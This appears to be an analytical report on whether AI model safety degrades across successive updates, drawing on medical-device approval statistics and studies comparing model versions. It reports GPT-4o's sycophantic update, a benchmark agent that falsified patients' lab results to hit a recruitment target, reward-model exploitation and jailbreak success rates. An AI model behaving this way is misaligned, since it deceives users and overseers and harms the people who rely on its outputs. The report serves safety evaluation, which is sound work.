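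Feng and colleagues tested six policies. Blind approves every update, and Fixed always keeps the first version. Reset compares each proposal with the latest approved version (a rolling baseline), while Baseline compares it with the first version (a fixed baseline). BAC and BABR compare it with every version approved so far.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version. The policy has to limit these errors because every bad proposal has some chance of passing. If that chance is 5 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent bad proposals will pass. BAC sets an error budget, which in the simulations was an average of 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time points. Each proposal uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window.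 BAC compares each proposal with the approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure.

Without the moving window, the budget would run out, and even good updates would have almost no chance of approval. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") is another way to regain budget. It makes a version a benchmark if the data show that it is at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. Each new benchmark allows the developer more tests. BABR does not grant extra tests for ordinary approvals, because a developer could collect them by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

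### A decline that passes every comparison

To provoke bio-creep, Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose proposals each lose half the margin on one measure and gain a quarter of it on the other. The measures switch roles in the next proposal. With a margin of 5 points, each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, so it is acceptable compared with the previous version.

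ContaCT's approved figures, 87 per cent sensitivity and 89 per cent specificity, are a convenient starting point for the calculation below, which assumes that reviewers can measure both perfectly.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the previous version | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.00% | 89.00% | | |
| 1 | 84.50% | 90.25% | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 85.75% | 87.75% | Passes | Fails |
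| 7 | 80.75% | 86.50% | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | 74.50% | 76.50% | Passes | Fails |

Each pair of updates takes 1.25 points off both measures, so ten pairs take off 12.5. The original program would miss 13 of every 100 blockages, and after twenty updates it would miss about 25. The reviewer of each update could truthfully report that it had improved something and made nothing worse by more than 2.5 points.

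Comparing updates with the original stops the decline at the second update, when both measures are 1.25 points lower. That loss is well within the margin, and the update fails only because the rule also requires an improvement somewhere. If the reviewers had applied only the margin, the developer could have continued until the seventh update, when sensitivity is 6.25 points below the original.

### Results of the simulations

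Real reviewers must estimate these measures from a limited number of patients, and the simulations include that uncertainty. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) ran each simulation 50 times and list the settings and results in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, the preprint of the same study. The table shows average sensitivity. Specificity was almost identical in both cases.

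| Policy | Steady decline: sensitivity at the end | Ups and downs: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 76.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 78.7% |

In the steady-decline scenario, Reset lost about seven points on both measures after approving about nine updates, while the other policies that tested proposals lost about one point. Reset could have approved far more updates, since the simulation had 200 time points and every proposal was acceptable relative to the version then in use. It probably approved so few because a gain of 1.25 points is hard to demonstrate with a limited sample, so requiring proof slowed the decline but did not stop it.

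When the developer's proposals instead improved for 15 time points and then alternated between ten points of decline and ten of improvement, Reset had the highest average. The published article says that Baseline did worst of all, but in the preprint's table it is slightly ahead of Blind and well ahead of Fixed, so it was the worst only of the policies that tested proposals.

Baseline failed because it compared each update with the first version, which had become too easy to beat. Once the program had improved by ten points, an update that lost five of them was still better than the original, so Baseline approved it. Reset rejected most such updates because they were worse than the current version on both measures. A fixed baseline therefore keeps the program from becoming worse than the version reviewers first accepted, but allows updates to undo later improvements.

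Comparing each proposal with both the first version and the latest one would not fully solve this. Suppose a program improves from 80 to 90 per cent on both measures, and then its updates start to alternate small losses and gains as in the steady decline. Each update is acceptable relative to the latest version, and almost all of them still beat the first, so the program can slip most of the way back to 80. Only a comparison with the version at the peak would stop it. BAC and BABR include that version because they compare each proposal with every approved one. Feng and colleagues introduced this requirement because of bio-creep, but the results for the ups and downs show that it also preserves improvements. It lowered the average very little there, since BAC's was only 0.4 points below Reset's.

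The drawback of a stricter policy was larger when the developer kept proposing large, real improvements. Average sensitivity over that shorter simulation was 79.0 per cent under Blind, 77.1 under Reset and 75.3 under BAC, because the stricter policy kept patients on older, weaker versions for longer. In another simulation, the developer retrained the program on a growing pool of data. Blind again did best, and every policy except Fixed ended at about 95 or 96 per cent. So the choice of baseline matters most when some proposals are harmful.

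Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### Losses that the test misses

In these simulations, an update was approved only if a test showed that it was acceptable. Reviewers can instead approve an update unless the test finds that it is significantly worse. A stated margin of zero then gives little protection, because a small test will miss small losses.

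Suppose a developer tests each version of a model on 500 prompts and counts unsafe answers. The original fails on 2 per cent of them, and each update adds one percentage point. To judge whether a rise could be chance, a reviewer can calculate

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/500),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p is their average. The denominator is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm if z is above about 1.64. If every version fails exactly as often as its true rate predicts, the results are as follows.

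| Comparison | Failures out of 500 | z | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and update 1 | 10 and 15 | 1.0 | No |
| Updates 1 and 2 | 15 and 20 | 0.9 | No |
| Updates 2 and 3 | 20 and 25 | 0.8 | No |
| Original and update 2 | 10 and 20 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Original and update 3 | 10 and 25 | 2.6 | Yes |

After three updates the model gives two and a half times as many unsafe answers, but none of the three reviews has found a significant worsening. The steps also become harder to detect as the model gets worse, because chance variation is larger at a failure rate of 5 per cent than at 2 per cent.

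In practice the counts would vary. The test's power (its chance of detecting a real loss of a given size) is only about 26 per cent for the first update and lower for the next two. If the developer used fresh prompts for every comparison, all three updates would pass a little under half the time. Comparing the latest version with the original has a 58 per cent chance of detecting the loss after two updates and an 83 per cent chance after three. These figures assume that the two versions' results are independent. If both versions answer the same prompts, a test that compares them prompt by prompt may be more sensitive.

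Finding no significant worsening is therefore much weaker than demonstrating non-inferiority, because having too little data makes it easier for an update to pass the first test. To demonstrate non-inferiority, the developer has to rule out a loss larger than the margin, so an update tested on too little data fails.

This protection requires many test prompts. To show that a model with a 2 per cent failure rate has not become worse by one percentage point, the developer needs about 2,400 prompts for each version. That number gives an update with no real loss an 80 per cent chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With only 500 prompts for each version, the developer would need a margin of at least about 2.2 points to have the same chance of passing, which would let the failure rate more than double. Drug trials involve a similar trade-off, and Gladstone and Vach suggest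 that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

Even with 2,400 prompts, testing against a rolling baseline would not stop a slow decline. An update that raises the failure rate by half a point would still pass about a third of the time. The developer could use a smaller margin, but the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. To keep the total loss over ten updates within one point, each comparison would need a margin of a tenth of a point and about 240,000 prompts per version. Comparing the tenth update directly with the original, at a margin of one point, needs only about 2,400, which is a strong practical reason to use a fixed baseline.

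A large sample does not help if the test cannot tell a good product from a bad one. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, explains that a trial with this flaw may find no difference between two treatments and so appear to demonstrate non-inferiority. Patients who switch treatments during a trial can cause the same problem by making the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. A safety test for AI models would be just as uninformative if every version handled its prompts easily, however many prompts it contained.

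### When losses cancel

Missed losses matter less if updates also bring gains that nobody notices. Suppose each update moves a model's safety score up or down at random, typically by half a point, with no tendency in either direction. Some of these changes cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting score grows with the square root of the number of updates. That distance is 2.5 points after 25 updates and 5 points after 100.

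Now suppose that each update also loses a tenth of a point on average. These losses don't cancel out, so their total grows in proportion to the number of updates. It reaches 2.5 points after 25 updates, about the same as the random part, and 10 points after 100, about twice the random part. The loss would still be hard to see in any single update, because the random movement is typically five times larger. Even with perfect measurements, a reviewer would need about 100 updates to be reasonably confident that the average change was below zero.

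Random drift can also do harm. After 25 updates, about one model in six would be more than 2.5 points below its starting score by chance alone. A reviewer who compares the latest version with the original can discover such a loss without knowing whether it came from chance or from a consistent tendency.

Consistent tendencies often come from developers' goals. Feng and colleagues mention manufacturers who want a simpler or cheaper program, for example one that uses fewer inputs, and who may lower its accuracy with each change. A language-model developer who repeatedly rewards answers that users like could weaken the same safety property in every update. Reviewers counteract these tendencies when they reject the worst proposals, so approved updates should be better on average than proposed ones. But they can do this only for properties they measure. A property that no test covers will decline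 if the developer's other goals work against it.

### Measures, data and patients that change

Feng and colleagues' results depend on conditions that many products do not meet. The reviewers must know in advance which measures matter, which is easier for a program that looks for one kind of blockage than for a general chatbot. With the right measures, testing the whole program can reveal interactions between changes as well as losses that add up, but it would miss an interaction that affects something the reviewers don't measure.

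Reviewers also need fresh data with known correct answers. For GRAIL's blood test for cancer, another of the paper's examples, the correct answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, so the company could release several updates before it knew how well the first one had worked. The test result may also change what patients and doctors do, which makes the correct answer even harder to establish.

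Using the same test data for every update saves money but can let harmful changes through. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who learned only whether each of 50 proposals had passed or failed on the same 100 cases. The developer deliberately exploited these results by pushing each successful change further in the same direction. The program was already as good as it could be, so every change made it worse. Yet in 75 per cent of runs, at least one inferior version passed ordinary testing. The test results also showed an improvement of at least 0.02 in the program's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when that ability had fallen by 0.025 on average. A fixed baseline alone did not prevent these errors, since the tests compared every proposal with the original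 version. Stricter tests that accounted for the repeated use of the data kept the error rate at the intended 10 per cent. Few developers would exploit the data deliberately, but an honest developer can make the same mistake by keeping whatever happens to pass.

The population must also stay much the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which one version was better at some times and a second version at others, so that a bad update could look good during the test. BAC ended with a sensitivity of about 63 per cent, while keeping the first version gave 77 per cent. It also becomes unclear in such a case what counts as a bad approval, because an update that is worse this month may be better next month.

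Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to relax this condition. Her method learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and the program can decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. She shows that the average error stays below that penalty plus a margin if the population changes only gradually. In simulations, the method approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable and declined to predict more often when performance kept dropping. The FDA later worked with Feng and others on methods for frequently updated medical software. The project page, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, lists changes in patients and clinical practice as one reason such software needs updating. A manufacturer that keeps the original version to avoid drift may therefore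 still see the software become less accurate.

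## Whether AI models drift as they are updated

Calculations and simulations show that a series of approved updates can make a product worse, but they don't show whether this happens to real AI models. Developers' accounts of failed updates are the best evidence on how changes interact. The most useful evidence on how changes accumulate comes from researchers who give older and newer models the same test.

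### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

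The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (the information that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations). One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal probably also rewarded sycophancy directly, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

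For example, suppose the primary signal has six of the ten units of weight in training, and engineers then add three new signals with one unit each. The primary signal's share falls from 60 to 46 per cent, but no single addition lowers it by more than six points.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, although the Model Spec discouraged it and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers nevertheless said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

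By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to check before the release. He thinks the company added complexity to its training faster than it expanded its tests. As an outsider, he also guesses that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it, since reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase.

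All this happened within one release, which OpenAI had evaluated as a whole. The incident therefore shows that changes can combine to do harm and still pass a review of the complete model, but it does not show a slow decline over many releases. Comparing the model with a fixed baseline would not have helped, because OpenAI did not test for sycophancy. If it had, a comparison with the previous version would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, since users noticed the difference within days.

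It is also uncertain whether the changes interacted, meaning that each was harmless alone but together they made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial without a launch test for sycophancy, so each may have made the model slightly more sycophantic, with the effects adding up within a single release. OpenAI could have checked by training versions with one change each and measuring their sycophancy, but its account mentions no such experiment.

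A developer releases only one combination of changes at a time, so it can test that one and ignore the rest, provided its tests cover the property that the changes affect. Testing every combination would soon become impractical, because ten changes contain 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs.

### Small changes to Claude

Anthropic has published two accounts of small changes that made its Claude models less useful. The accounts concern the quality of answers, not safety, but they show that a developer's tests can miss such changes.

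Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that run the models. On 5 August 2025 about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, which unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

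A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token on one type of chip, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a different fault, in the step that quickly finds the most probable tokens. After the engineers removed it, that step sometimes returned completely wrong results.

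This is the clearest case of interaction in either company's accounts. The engineers had a good reason to add the workaround and, eight months later, an apparently good reason to remove it. To foresee the problem, a reviewer who examined only the removal would have needed to know about a fault nobody had yet found. Testing the complete system could have revealed it, but Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

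In spring 2026 users complained about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, and it accepted the loss. It reversed the change on 7 April because users said they preferred better answers.
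- On 26 March it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no decline, but "in combination with other prompt changes" the instruction made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

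These changes support the second premise of the drift argument, because Anthropic tolerated the loss from reduced reasoning and failed to detect the other two losses. It learned how much the length limits mattered only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

The lower reasoning setting and the deletion bug overlapped for twelve days but affected different groups of users. From outside, the result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely.

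OpenAI and Anthropic corrected these problems within days or weeks, largely because users complained. This is evidence that models won't drift indefinitely in ways users notice and dislike. It is less reassuring about safety, because someone who receives dangerous instructions that an earlier version would have refused to give has no reason to complain.

### Safety tests on older and newer models

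If losses of safety accumulate, newer models should do worse than older ones on the same test. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave four models, and later their successors, 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Half of the prompts included an image as well as text. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it.

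The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 19 per cent for GPT-4o to 27 per cent for GPT-5, and from 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 per cent between two Pixtral models from the French company Mistral, and from 39 to 34 per cent between two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The rise for GPT came entirely from prompts with images, where the rate went from 9 to 27 per cent. With text-only prompts, slightly fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o.

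The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The figures above come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, which would make both rises larger. Ford and colleagues also used 17 raters for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, so the standard of judgement may have shifted. The rates may have risen partly because the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often. A developer may reduce refusals on purpose, because a model that refuses too much is of little use.

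In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In each of 40 scenarios, the agent had a target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one scenario, it had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients and called the originals data entry errors. One version of each scenario required the agent to meet the target, and another only described the result as desirable. A panel of AI models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule.

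Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on older and newer models from nine product lines.

| Product line | Versions | Older: runs with violations | Newer: runs with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
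| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 and 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate rose in four product lines and fell in five. Only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to be explained by sampling noise. However, the average severity of the agents' conduct clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. Across all nine lines, the mean change in the rate was a rise of 1.3 percentage points and the median was a fall of 1.3 points, so gains and losses roughly cancelled on average, as in the drug trials.

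The rise in GPT's rate could be the kind of decline that the drift argument predicts, but the study cannot show this. It compares only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, not the versions between them, so the rate may have risen gradually over several releases or jumped in one. A single jump would mean that testing failed to catch one bad update, which calls for a better test but not necessarily a different baseline.

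#### Four generations of one model

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) followed a model family for longer: Gemma, a series that Google lets anyone download. Mitra's software repeatedly altered and recombined hostile prompts and kept the most successful of each kind. Another AI model judged whether Gemma's answers were harmful. Of the prompts kept at the end, 21.3 per cent succeeded against Gemma 1, 19.0 per cent against Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent against Gemma 4.

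Mitra ran the search only three times per model, which is too few for any difference to be statistically significant. But all three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Plain harmful requests, without the search, also succeeded most often on Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images. Mitra suspects this change disrupted the earlier safety training, though he lists other explanations.

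The newest model, Gemma 4, was the safest overall, so the results do not fit a steady decline. But an overall score can improve while safety in one area gets much worse. Attacks aimed at producing misinformation succeeded 7 per cent of the time on Gemma 1 and 53 per cent of the time on Gemma 4, although the second figure varied widely between runs. A reviewer who compared only Gemma 4's overall score with that of Gemma 3 or Gemma 1 would have recorded an improvement.

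Mitra also tried attacks developed against one generation on the others, and they succeeded 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 12.3 per cent for attacks developed against Gemma 4 itself. A developer that keeps reusing an old set of attacks may therefore conclude that each new model is much safer than it is. To keep a baseline fixed, a developer has to hold both versions to the same standard but can test them with different prompts.

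#### Evidence of improvement

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which compares 72 models, provides the broadest evidence of improvement. Newer models tended to break safety rules less often. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. The trend was similar among proprietary models and those that anyone can download. However, particular product lines can get worse even as models from many developers improve overall, as some did in the tests by Ford and Li and their colleagues.

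Improvement can also be uneven over time. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examines the gap between how well the code a model writes works and how secure that code is. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot product lines, the gap was smaller for the newest version than for the first, but it had widened in between. The widening was visible when each model made 50 attempts at a task, but not when it made one. A developer that compared its newest model with its first would correctly find an improvement, but would miss the period in which people had used less secure versions.

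None of these studies tests each successive update to one deployed model. They compare major versions, often many months and several updates apart, so whether small changes accumulate over many updates is still untested. Detecting a slow decline in a single safety property would require testing a series such as OpenAI's frequent updates to its Instant line. The studies do show that newer models are not consistently safer or less safe than older ones.

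### Losses behind an average gain

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail at tasks it used to do correctly. The evidence comes from tests of ability, not safety. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates that raised small models' average accuracy by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and each newer version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

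Sheng and Lu also tried to predict these losses from signals such as the newer model's confidence and how much its probabilities had changed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions but was less reliable on harder mathematics and code, and no signal was best everywhere. Developers therefore cannot rely on a simple signal to find what an update has broken.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some apparent losses are only noise. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 to 47.7 per cent in Qwen 3. Accuracy improved on 306 questions and fell on 254, in each case by more than measurement error could explain. A further check that randomly shuffled the version labels confirmed that there were more improvements than chance would produce, but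 did not confirm the same for the losses. Qwen 3 did worse in law but better in three other subjects. Llama 3.1 was also better on average than the version before it, but did worse in physics.

In the best-known older example, GPT-4's accuracy on a single task, identifying prime numbers, fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023 (Chen and colleagues, cited by Cacioli).

If the same is true of safety tests, an improved average could hide new dangers. Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 harmful requests. The old version answers 50 of them and the new one answers 40, including 25 that the old version refused. Whether the new version is safer then depends on how dangerous those 25 answers are compared with the 35 that it no longer gives.

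A rolling baseline makes such losses easy to forget. If version two answers a dangerous request that version one refused, a reviewer who compares the two request by request can see the loss. But if version three also answers it, comparing version three with version two shows no change, and a reviewer can find the loss only by going back to the results for version one.

### What repeated training does to safety

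Experiments with repeated training offer the most direct test of one possible cause of accumulation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, often to adapt it to a particular job. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that after researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on harmless examples of school mathematics, the sentiment of short texts, and programming, attacks on the models succeeded more often. Adding harmful examples to the training made the models even more vulnerable.

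One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found in research cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. Further training on any subject can easily change how answers begin, and a model that no longer opens with a refusal may go on to comply.

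If one round of training weakens safety, several rounds might weaken it further. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that adapting a model to one field after another compounds the problem, and that existing defences address only a single adaptation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise treats the danger as inherent in every step of fine-tuning. Losses could plausibly accumulate this way, but a loss in one round does not imply an equal loss in the next. The first round may cause most of the damage, or a later round may happen to restore some of what an earlier one removed.

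The sequential fine-tuning paper also describes an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. A developer may therefore repair much of the loss by ending every update with a new round of safety training. Another possible defence is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into the new material.

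For this reason, the fine-tuning experiments probably overstate the danger in a developer's own updates. They mostly show the effects of training a model for a narrow purpose without safety training. OpenAI includes safety among the rewards it uses in post-training, so its updates can strengthen safety as well as weaken it. The experiments are a better guide to what may happen when a business downloads a model and repeatedly adapts it, since the business may not have the original safety data or the developer's tests.

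### Risk ratings from one model to the next

Developers also publish their own judgements of risk, which are harder to compare than test results. Anthropic rated risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The rating may have risen because the newer model behaves worse, but a rating can also rise because a model is more capable, the assessment covers a danger that the previous one left out, or the assessors have become more cautious.

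Verbal ratings are also too coarse to show slow drift. A label such as "low" covers a range, so risk could rise with each of several models while the label stays the same. When the label does change, the newest model may have added no more risk than those before it. Tracing drift through such documents requires the test results behind the label and a fixed definition of the risk.

A developer can also lose a safeguard while the model's behaviour stays the same. OpenAI has stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning decreased, meaning that people are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Testing only the final answers would not reveal this loss, just as a refinery can run normally with a broken alarm.

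### How models differ from plants

Some of the worst creeping changes in plants have no direct equivalent in models. A stored model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, unlike steel, which corrodes on its own. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a refinery cannot return to its condition of ten years ago. A developer can also run thousands of tests on a complete model without endangering anyone, which makes harmful combinations of changes easier to look for than in a working plant.

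The system that people use can still get worse even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were in the software and servers that run Claude, so a test of the stored parameters on correctly working equipment would have found nothing wrong. A model does not wear out, but it can become less safe without an update because people invent new ways to attack it after its release.

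Training a new base model may stop small losses from accumulating, because it discards the parameters that earlier updates altered. By contrast, a site that replaces one old vessel keeps the earlier changes to the rest of the plant. But the developer may use the same reward signals, similar data and the same incomplete tests for the new model, which can reproduce the old weakness. A new base also brings changes too large to count as creeping, as Gemma 3 may have done.

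In one respect models are worse placed than plants. An operator usually wants to make the same product with no more hazardous material than before. AI developers deliberately make their models more capable, and capability is also what makes a failure dangerous. A useful approximation is

risk = failure rate × average harm per failure.

Suppose a model gives unsafe help in 2 per cent of tests, and each update leaves that figure unchanged but raises the average harm of a failure by 10 per cent. After seven updates the risk has almost doubled, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. Reviewers could truthfully report after each update that the model was no more likely to fail than the previous version. To keep the risk constant, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate to about 1 per cent. A non-inferiority margin on the failure rate would not prevent this kind of drift, because the failure rate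 never rises.

Updates that share a goal can also keep weakening the same property, whereas many plant modifications have unrelated purposes. The five major updates to GPT-4o all focused on personality and helpfulness, so each may have rewarded agreement a little more. But OpenAI's account of the incident includes no sycophancy measurements for those versions, and sycophancy may have increased suddenly with the April update. Developers also repeatedly try to improve safety, which may be why newer models did better in the comparison of 72.

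The fourth premise is that no later check compares the whole system with what reviewers first accepted. Such a check is easier to make for an AI model than for a refinery, because OpenAI already tests the combined model before each launch, while a refinery has to arrange a special study of the whole plant. But whether the premise holds also depends on which earlier version's results the developer compares with the new ones.

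## Which earlier version to compare with

A developer that keeps its old models can test a new one against any of them. The same update can look like a small loss compared with one version and a large loss compared with another. Reviewers can also set an absolute limit, or compare the product with what competitors sell.

### One series of updates, five verdicts

Suppose a developer measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, using so many test prompts that chance hardly matters. The original version, which the developer fully assessed, fails on 4 per cent of them. Reviewers could apply any of these rules to an update:

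- **Previous version:** the failure rate may be at most one percentage point above that of the version just before.
- **Last fully assessed version:** it may be at most one point above the original's.
- **Every approved version:** it may be at most one point above the lowest rate of any earlier version.
- **Absolute limit:** it may not exceed 6 per cent.
- **Competitor's model:** it may not exceed the rate of the leading rival's model. That rate is 5 per cent at first, but the rival brings out a new model with a rate of 7 per cent before the fifth update.

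The table assumes that the developer releases every version whatever the verdict, so that all five rules judge the same series.

| Update | Failure rate | Previous | Last fully assessed | Every approved | Limit | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 3.8% | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 4.6% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
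| 4 | 5.4% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 6.2% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 6 | 5.8% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Comparing each update with the previous version blocks only update 2, which is safer than the original but undoes most of the first update's improvement. The rate then climbs from 3.8 to 6.2 per cent in three approved steps. Comparing each update with the fully assessed original allows the developer to lose the whole improvement, but stops the decline at update 4.

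The strictest rule compares each update with every approved version. It rejects even update 6, which improves on the version in use. A developer following this rule would never have released update 2, though, so users would still have the version with a rate of 2.5 per cent. A strict rule can also block useful updates, as it did in the simulations by Feng and colleagues.

An absolute limit prevents the worst outcome but allows any loss below it, including a sudden jump from 2.5 to 5.9 per cent. The competitor rule rejects update 4 but accepts the more dangerous update 5, because the rival's model has become worse in the meantime.

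The second rule also depends on what happens at the next full assessment. Suppose the developer fully assesses update 3 and accepts it. The baseline is then 4.6 per cent instead of 4, and update 4 passes. If the developer checks only that the model is not much worse than at the last full assessment, the losses can still add up, though more slowly. With a margin of one point, a model could lose 24 points over 24 updates judged one by one, but four points if a full assessment follows every six updates. To stop the drift completely, the developer has to judge at each full assessment whether the present level of risk is acceptable.

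### Medical devices judged by their predecessors

The United States has used a rolling baseline for medical devices for about fifty years. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

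The FDA may have cleared the predicate itself as equivalent to an older device, and that device as equivalent to a still older one. Many of these chains end with a device that was on sale before May 1976, when Congress gave the FDA its main powers over devices. The agency may never have assessed that first device for safety and effectiveness.

The real margin depends on what the manufacturer measured, even though on paper it is zero and such a chain should not decline. The FDA clears many devices based on laboratory tests without a clinical trial, and these tests will not show a difference that appears only after five years in a patient's body.

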